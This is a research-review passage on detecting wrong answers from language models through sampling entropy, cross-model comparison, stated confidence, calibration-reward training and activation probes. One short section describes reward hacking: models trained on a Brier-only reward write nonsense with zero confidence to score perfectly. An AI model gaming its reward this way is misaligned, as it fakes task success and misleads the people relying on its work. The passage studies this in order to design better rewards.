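The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed. If the four minority answers had each been a different date, the vote share would still be 0.6 but the entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. Converting either measure into a probability of failure requires a record of which past answers were right, since a vote share of 0.6 does not mean that the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

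### The 2024 study of semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

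The researchers tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Each model wrote one answer to each question with very little randomness, which the researchers marked right or wrong. It then wrote ten more with normal randomness, and the researchers calculated the entropy from those ten answers.

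Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. A version that only counts the answers in each group did about as well as one that uses token probabilities, so the method also works on models whose developers don't release those probabilities.

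The grouping step can cause false alarms. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

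### Results on newer models

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the AUROC of semantic entropy for several newer small models.

| Subject model | Trivia | Life sciences | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

The trivia results for two of the models are better than the 2024 average, but the medical results are clearly worse. On the medical questions, the token probability of a single answer from Llama did as well as semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.690, so the extra samples added nothing there, although they added a lot on trivia. *BEACON* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own questions. That paper promotes a rival method that combines 31 measures, so its test may understate how well semantic entropy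 works.

Reasoning models may consider and reject several answers within a single run. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured the AUROC of vote share for three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks.

| Subject area | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science, health and economics | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
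| Humanities, law and business | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

The researchers calculated the AUROC for each task before averaging, so differences in difficulty between subjects do not inflate these figures. The results vary a lot within each area. With eight samples, the AUROC was 0.835 for engineering and 0.668 for law.

Two samples can only agree or disagree, so they give a weak signal. Going from two samples to five helps more than going from five to eight.

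### Errors that every sample repeats

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. The model consistently answered "The Gangster", but the correct answer is "The Kentuckian". Such agreement gives a vote share of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero, the same values that consistently correct answers would give.

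All the samples come from one network, so they share any error it learned in training. An ensemble of forecasts from one weather model has the same weakness if the model always moves storms too slowly. Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to detect such errors. In a 2024 University of Oxford statement, Farquhar said the most dangerous failures of AI are the confident and systematic ones.

In a large share of failures, all the samples fall into a single meaning group. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), this share ranged from 39% of wrong answers on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents.

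Such failures limit the achievable AUROC. Zero is the lowest possible entropy, so a failure with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half a win. If f is the share of failures with zero entropy, then:

highest AUROC = 1 − f ÷ 2

This gives 0.805 for the ambiguous questions and 0.505, barely better than guessing, for the financial summaries. Token probabilities can recover part of the loss, because the model may have given its repeated answer a fairly low probability. In these single-group cases, the typical wrong answer had less certain tokens than the typical right one on six of the seven datasets. But the overlap was large. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers looked more certain than the median right answer, compared with the 50% expected from a useless measure.

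Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that high agreement among sampled answers to hard questions can be weak evidence that the answer is correct. He analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. The tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

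In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, yet the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1's error rate over all the cases was 52%, so high agreement hardly lowered the risk. Low agreement was a fairly good warning, since the figures imply an error rate of about 65% when agreement was lower. In weather forecasting, by contrast, a small spread among forecasts is more informative than a large one.

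The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions, but its samples agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong only 36% of the time. Ding suggests that training a model to be more helpful may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but he did not test this. He also notes that some GPQA questions appear to have wrong answer keys, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

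Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for only 35%. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Repeating a question word for word hides this problem, because every sample uses the same order.

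### Errors that begin early

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose that reasoning goes wrong in two ways. In a "committed failure", the model takes a wrong path early and stays on it. In "persistent uncertainty", it never settles, and signs of uncertainty build up until the end. They expect repeated sampling to detect the second kind but not the first, because a model that commits early may make the same mistake on every run.

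To tell the two apart, they calculated how uncertain the model's token choices were over the first 128, 256 and so on up to 2,048 tokens of its reasoning. A classifier then predicted failure from each of these openings and from the whole text. They scored it by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a predictor catches many failures with few false alarms. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing gives a score equal to the failure rate.

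They classed a combination of model and question set as committed if an opening predicted failure better than the whole text. For example, for Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.43 and the whole text scored 0.37. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, no opening did as well as the whole text, so they classed that combination as persistent uncertainty. Of the 23 combinations, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent.

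All 14 committed cases showed an advantage for the opening, but this is weaker evidence for this division than it appears, because cases were classed as committed for showing that advantage. Choosing the best of several openings also makes an advantage more likely to appear by chance, and the average advantage was only 0.013.

Thoria and colleagues tested repeated sampling on only three models, with 15 samples for each GPQA question. Agreement predicted failure much better than the token measures from a single run, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against about 0.42. Adding the token measures to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for the one committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent ones. If repeated sampling misses committed errors, the committed model should have gained the most, but it gained the least. None of the three gains was statistically clear, so the theory remains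 open, but the evidence that agreement predicts failure better than the token measures is stronger.

### Rewording the question

Weather centres can vary the starting state or the model, and Taparia and colleagues tried the equivalents for language models. They got five answers by rewording the question five times, by training five slightly different versions of the model, or by sampling five answers to the same wording. They then calculated semantic entropy from each set of five. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

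| Questions and model | Reworded question | Retrained versions | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School mathematics, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, repeated sampling worked best for the smaller model and rewording for the larger one. A larger model may give the same answer every time to one wording but a different answer to another, as GPT-4.1 did when Ding shuffled the options. The retrained versions did not help on trivia, probably because they all started from the same network and learned from the same data.

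Combining the two better measures helped. When rewording and resampling both produced little disagreement, 17% of the trivia answers were wrong, compared with 83% when both produced a lot.

The mathematics results are less reliable because Taparia and colleagues marked an answer correct if enough of its wording matched the reference answer. A solution with the right words can still end in the wrong number. Even so, the results show that a measure that works well on one task may not work on another.

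AUROC also depends on what is being predicted. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.949 on the same set of mathematics problems, using the entropy of answers that the model had checked and could revise. But it predicts which questions a model gets right in fewer than 70% of 32 attempts. That is easier than predicting whether one particular answer is wrong, because scoring each question over 32 attempts removes most of the luck.

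### Asking different models

Forecasters at NMC got useful warnings by comparing their forecast with those of other centres. Similarly, comparing a language model's answers with those of other models can catch an error that the model always repeats, if the other models do not share it.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They score the similarity of two answers on a scale where 1 means the same, and calculate:

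own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

cross-model disagreement = total disagreement − own disagreement

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 with each other but 0.40 with the other models' answers. Its own disagreement is 0.05 and the total is 0.60, so the cross-model part is 0.55. These values occur when the model keeps giving similar answers that differ from the other models' answers.

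In one set of tests, cross-model disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones best when the model's own answers agreed, which is where repeated sampling fails. Across ten tasks, total disagreement had a higher AUROC than disagreement among the model's own answers. It required no more samples, because it used two from each of five models instead of ten from one. The method helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

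*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a simpler check that uses only one other model. It measures the probability that the second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. If that probability is very low, the answer is likely wrong.

These checks are limited by how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had been picking wrong answers at random. On the second, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

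Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so comparing answers between models may become less effective at catching errors as models improve.

Disagreement between two models catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 of them, so disagreement flags nearly 19 of A's 20 errors. If instead both are wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 7.2, disagreement flags only about 13 of A's errors. The error rate among answers the models agree on rises from 2% to 9%.

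Ding found that GPT-4.1 shared errors with Anthropic's Claude models in a test of 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, which is too few to rule out chance. All four models in the comparison missed the same 6 questions, though some of those may have faulty answer keys.

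The choice of the second model can greatly affect how often it repeats the first model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated runs of two models. Across four example pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, both gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of the run pairs where at least one was wrong. A user who has past results for several models can look for a second model that shares few errors with the first.

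### Agents that repeat a task

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking a link or calling a program. Two runs may succeed by different routes, so comparing full sequences can exaggerate disagreement. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares only actions that the agent took in the same situation.

They run the agent ten times on a task and merge identical situations from different runs. For each situation, they calculate the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and each group of five contains 10 matching pairs, so the agreement is 20 ÷ 45 = 0.44. The score for the whole task is:

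consistency = Σ (runs that reached the situation × agreement there) ÷ total actions in all runs

A situation that only one run reached has an agreement of zero.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and the table gives the AUROC averaged over the three. The best earlier consistency measure compares the details of the actions at each step, whether or not the agent was in the same situation.

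| Tasks | New measure | Agent's stated confidence | Best earlier consistency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| Using apps (AppWorld) | 0.831 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.811 | 0.769 | 0.729 |

Consistency was also an unreliable sign of success on the shopping tasks, some of which had high consistency even though all ten runs failed. In nearly every run, the agent searches, picks a product, selects options and buys it, so it can buy the wrong product in much the same way every time.

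These scores are for an easier problem than forecasting a single run. Ma and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so a task with four failed runs still counted as a success. On the household tasks, part of the high score may also come from failed runs in which the agent wandered until it neared the 50-step limit. A user can often see that such a run has failed without comparing it with other runs.

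### The cost in extra runs

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, although the samples can be generated in parallel. Computing semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers' meanings. This takes 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten agree, and up to 90 if they all differ.

Ma and colleagues spent about $245 running GPT-5.4 mini ten times on each of 502 agent tasks, or roughly 49 cents per task instead of 5 cents for a single run. They could reset their simulated environments after each run, but an agent that sends real emails or places real orders cannot safely repeat a task ten times. A user would need a simulated copy of the environment.

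Several methods reduce the number of samples needed. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus emerges. The rule used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, and the majority answers were just as accurate. Thoria and colleagues used the token probabilities from one run to decide which questions needed more runs. They could skip the extra 14 runs for the most certain 20% of questions with one model, and 30% with another, without missing any of the errors that remained after a majority vote.

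Adding a different kind of evidence can also work better than adding samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* averaged the vote share with the confidence the model stated in words. In mathematics, this average had an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, compared with 0.794 for the vote share alone with eight samples.

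## Asking the model whether it will be right

Asking a model how sure it is requires only one short question, so it takes much less compute than sampling ten answers. The reply carries some information that repeated sampling lacks, which is why averaging it with the vote share worked so well in mathematics. On its own, the reply is a flawed forecast, because models without special training usually state too much confidence and separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Training can remove most of the overconfidence on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the ranking of answers by confidence usually degrades less than the accuracy of the probabilities.

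### Three ways to ask

The voter can ask the chatbot, before it answers, how likely it is to get the registration deadline right.

She can also wait until the model gives the date and then ask how sure it is. The model replies with a percentage or a phrase, which many papers call verbalised confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, offers models ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for probabilities above 0.9.

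P(True) is also measured after the model answers. A researcher shows the model the question with the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to "true" as the next token. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, while stated confidence tends to bunch on a few high values. However, measuring it requires access to token probabilities, which many developers do not release.

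### The first tests, in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked with language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

On trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and programming, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the average answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, most values were too close to 0.5 to be informative. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers. P(True) can then reflect disagreement among the samples as well as the model's assessment of a single answer.

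Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models.

P(IK) is a forecast the model makes before answering, and it requires training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output on the network was trained to predict the label, so in effect it learned to predict the model's success rate on each question. The researchers also considered having the model write its forecast as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

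The table shows what happened when they tested the largest model on other tasks.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC (Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 (0.151) | 0.873 (0.145) |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 (0.194) | 0.987 (0.042) |
| Missing last word | 0.606 (0.431) | 0.853 (0.108) |
| Python functions | 0.687 (0.164) | 0.881 (0.109) |
| School mathematics | 0.624 (0.200) | 0.752 (0.121) |

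After training on trivia alone, P(IK) resembled Forecaster C on arithmetic. It ranked the problems very well, but its probabilities were poor. On the missing-word task, it gave low scores to nearly every question. Training on more tasks improved its forecasts on every task, including school mathematics, which neither training set contained.

As in Guo and colleagues' test, these AUROCs are for identifying questions with a success rate above 0.5, which is easier than forecasting whether a single answer will be correct.

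### Too much confidence in its own answers

Most of the 2022 models had learned only to continue text. Chatbots are trained further to follow instructions and please users, which damages calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found this in an early chat model and largely corrected it by flattening all its probabilities with one fixed setting, so the further training had preserved the ranking of the answers.

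*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how much instruction training harms calibration in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' answer probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the ECE further, to 0.22.

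They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The model saw a question and one of the four options, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and had to say how likely that option was to be right. Only the apparent speaker changed. The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

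| Question put to the model | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Percentage | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.11 |

Flattery of the user would have shifted the results in the opposite direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that there was good reason for it. The bias also appeared on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

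Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. The voter could open a new chat and paste in the question and the date, as if she had found the date herself. Even then, some overconfidence remains. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

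It is less clear that the remedy helps to identify wrong answers. Three quarters of the options in the main test were wrong, so lowering confidence on every option will improve both ECE and the Brier score, as relabelling does for Forecaster C. There is some sign that the remedy also improves ranking, since models gave one group of wrong options up to 60% confidence when the options seemed to be their own, but almost none when they came from the user. Otherwise, confidence fell by about the same amount for right and wrong answers.

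### Asking about effort

It may be better to ask the model about something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) borrowed six other questions from the psychology of how people evaluate themselves. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. It also rated how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals, and gave its confidence last. The researchers treat these ratings only as signals and take no position on whether a model has anything like self-esteem.

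They tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from coding to understanding proverbs. Effort was most often the best predictor of failure, with less effort taken to mean a lower risk of failure. Ability also did well. The best rating for each model beat confidence by 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC on average. That gap somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of seven ratings will beat any particular one partly by chance. But effort also added more than any other rating to a statistical model that already included confidence. The three emotional ratings added almost nothing.

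Pooling 38 tasks raises the same doubt as Roulston's pooled weather data, because effort ratings may only separate hard subjects from easy ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort was still most often the best predictor within single subject areas. This answers part of the objection, although each area contained several tasks. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning. Ability and confidence were usually better for recalling facts, which makes sense if a model works no harder to recall a wrong fact than a right one.

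Averaging the seven ratings made the forecasts worse. A classifier trained on past results to combine them raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 over confidence alone, depending on the models and task difficulty. Such a classifier is an assessor that uses the model's own ratings as its features.

The ratings can also help before the model answers. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to answer every hard question, it got 28.2% right. When it could decline, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35.2% if it first rated its confidence, 39.4% if it rated its effort, and 41.5% if it rated confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best because it hardly ever declined, even though its forecasts before answering became more informative.

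GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are about a year old, and there is little evidence of this kind on newer leading models. Developers publish test results in documents called system cards, but these often don't cover whether a model's confidence would have warned the user of a mistake. For example, a card that Anthropic published in April 2026 lists, under honesty, tests of factual hallucinations and of questions with false premises, which may measure only how often a model is wrong.

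### Training a model to know when to ask for help

A model that learns to assess its ability at a task may become worse at that task. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues studied this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), using six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before attempting a problem, the model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

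The researchers ran each model five times on every training problem to see which it could solve. They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct choice, in some versions with a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice matched its record and −1 if it did not.

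Supervised training on the choice alone badly damaged the models' other abilities. On average, they kept 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. When the training included explanations, they kept between 83% and 91%. After reinforcement learning, they performed as well as before.

Yang and colleagues retested every trained model to compare its choices with what it could do after training. Their main score is macro F1, which averages how well the model identifies the problems it can solve and the ones it cannot. A perfect score is 1, and a model that attempts everything scores below 0.5 unless it can solve everything. The table gives the results of reinforcement learning for two of the models.

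| Test subject and model | Untrained | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science, Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Coding, Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Much of the gain carried over to a subject the models had not been trained on. Training on science helped the models on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, at least for the 4-billion-parameter model.

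The mathematics scores look better than they are because the problems came from an easy, a medium and a very hard benchmark, so a model could do well by recognising the benchmark. Yang and colleagues checked this by shuffling each model's choices within each benchmark, which keeps the number of delegated problems the same but removes any information about individual problems. Macro F1 fell by only 0.03 to 0.10, so the models learned something about individual problems, but most of the score came from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. On a separate set of olympiad problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.67. It chose to attempt 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest.

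The other feature is the definition of a solvable problem. In mathematics, a problem counted as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. A problem with a success rate of 0.2 passes that test about two thirds of the time, even though four out of five answers to it are wrong. For science, where a lucky guess is more likely, the researchers required three correct attempts out of five. This stricter threshold is closer to what a user who sees only one answer wants to know.

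### Rewarding honest confidence

A choice between solving and delegating is not a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence together. Standard reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Their reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

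reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Here correctness is 1 or 0, and q is the stated confidence. Let p be the true probability that the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives:

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model can make the last term zero only by stating q = p, so for any given answer it earns the most by stating its true probability of being right. With p = 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. An honest model earns p², which is larger when the answer is more likely to be right, so the best strategy is to give the most probable answer and state its true probability.

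The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model loses p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found almost exactly this in four tests, where models trained on the Brier score alone got between 0.1% and 1.7% of the questions right, with an ECE below 0.01. In three of those tests, models were also trained on correctness minus the Brier score, and they got 19%, 71% and 76% right.

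Not every scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score also makes it optimal to report honest confidence in a given answer, but its penalties have no limit. When it is added to correctness, an answer with an even chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

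Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. They trained another copy on mathematics and tested both on datasets not used in training.

| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | AUROC (ECE), ordinary reward | Accuracy, confidence reward | AUROC (ECE), confidence reward |
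|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 0.50 (0.37) | 62.1% | 0.69 (0.03) |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.50 (0.46) | 56.2% | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% | 0.47 (0.26) | 72.7% | 0.67 (0.10) |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 0.52 (0.49) | 50.9% | 0.60 (0.25) |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. The new reward made it moderately useful, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model trained on HotpotQA was tested on other datasets, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.21. On a new kind of question, its confidence would therefore rank answers fairly well but be misleading as a probability. When this model gave contradictory answers to the same new question, its confidences in them added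 up to more than 1.

Even on HotpotQA, the forecasts are only modestly better than always stating the average accuracy, which would give a Brier score of 0.235. Their score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, so most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence.

The derivation shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not that training will reach it. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones earns the most by always stating its average accuracy, as Forecaster A does. Wang and colleagues saw roughly this when they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward and AUROC did not rise. Damani and colleagues also had their model analyse its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, but this was not the main cause of the gain. Without the analysis, their model's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, while adding the analysis to the ordinary model reduced its ECE only from 0.37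 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

### Report cards for small models

A small model on a phone could save computation by handing off the queries it would answer badly. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering, whether a judge (another language model, Llama 3.3 70B) would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The queries came from five datasets covering medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations.

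Reasoning models often predicted their grades fairly well, but the smaller models usually did no better than guessing. The researchers then added a report card to the prompt, listing the grade the model had received most often on each dataset. This requires no training, and it raised the share of correct predictions by an average of 55 percentage points for the model that benefited most.

They also fine-tuned four small models on their past grades, which made the report card unnecessary. Llama 3.2 1B gained 52 points on average, Llama 3.2 3B gained 24 and Llama 3.1 8B gained 7. MobileLLM, with 0.9 billion parameters, got 2 points worse on average, mainly because of a large drop on programming.

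These gains are probably weak evidence that a model can predict which individual queries it will fail. A model that recognises a competition problem and predicts the usual grade for such problems will predict correctly as often as the judge gives that grade. Ashley and colleagues note that prediction was strongest in the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. The test queries also came from the same five datasets as the report cards and the training data, so the study does not show whether either method works on other tasks.

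### Is the number only imitated language?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments that pointed to the same conclusion.

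Untrained confidence often fits this account. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of network components that do not respond to correctness, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. A model's bias toward its own answers also fits, because the evidence for an answer does not depend on who gave it.

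Imitation is a poor explanation of what happens after training, though. The confidence reward depends on whether the model's own answers are right, which a model would not learn by imitating how people talk. Yang and colleagues also compared their models' choices on coding problems with the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE. When they controlled for the other model's success rate, the choices correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate and at only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's. So the models had learned something about themselves beyond which problems are hard in general, although the correlations are weak. Even without such training, larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. The ratings also still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for answer length and an outside rating of task difficulty.

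None of this proves that a model inspects its own workings. It may have learned that questions of a certain kind usually go badly for it, which would be enough for the voter's purposes. The objection is strongest against the confidence figure an ordinary chatbot gives when asked, but even there the model may contain better information than it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a "readout failure", in which an informative signal exists inside the network but does not reach the text. The planned attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state the agreement among its own samples failed, and only a version devised afterwards worked.

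## Reading the model's internal activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a forecast of whether the model will fail. It is meant to recover information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. On large mathematics tests, probes usually reach an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.85 before the model has written a word. They need very little extra computation, because the model has to process the question anyway. On some tests they work less well when the model reasons for longer, and a probe with a high AUROC may still flag a failure too late for anyone to act.

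### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, and the list for the last token of the prompt can reflect everything before it. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) produces 29 of these last-token lists for each question, each with 2,048 numbers.

Building and using a probe takes five steps:

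1. **Run the prompt.** The builder feeds a question to the subject model and pauses before it generates anything.
2. **Save the activations.** The builder keeps the list of numbers at one layer for one of the last prompt tokens. In a chat model, these tokens are usually fixed markers that open the model's turn, but their activations still depend on the question before them.
3. **Record the outcome.** The model answers, and the builder marks the answer right or wrong.
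4. **Fit a logistic regression.** From many such questions, a standard algorithm finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high before right answers and low before wrong ones.
5. **Forecast.** For a new question, the builder repeats only the first two steps and applies the formula.

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Here the h values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. With two activations, 0.5 and −1.2, weights of 2 and −0.5, and a constant of −0.6, the sum is 1.0 and the forecast is 0.73.

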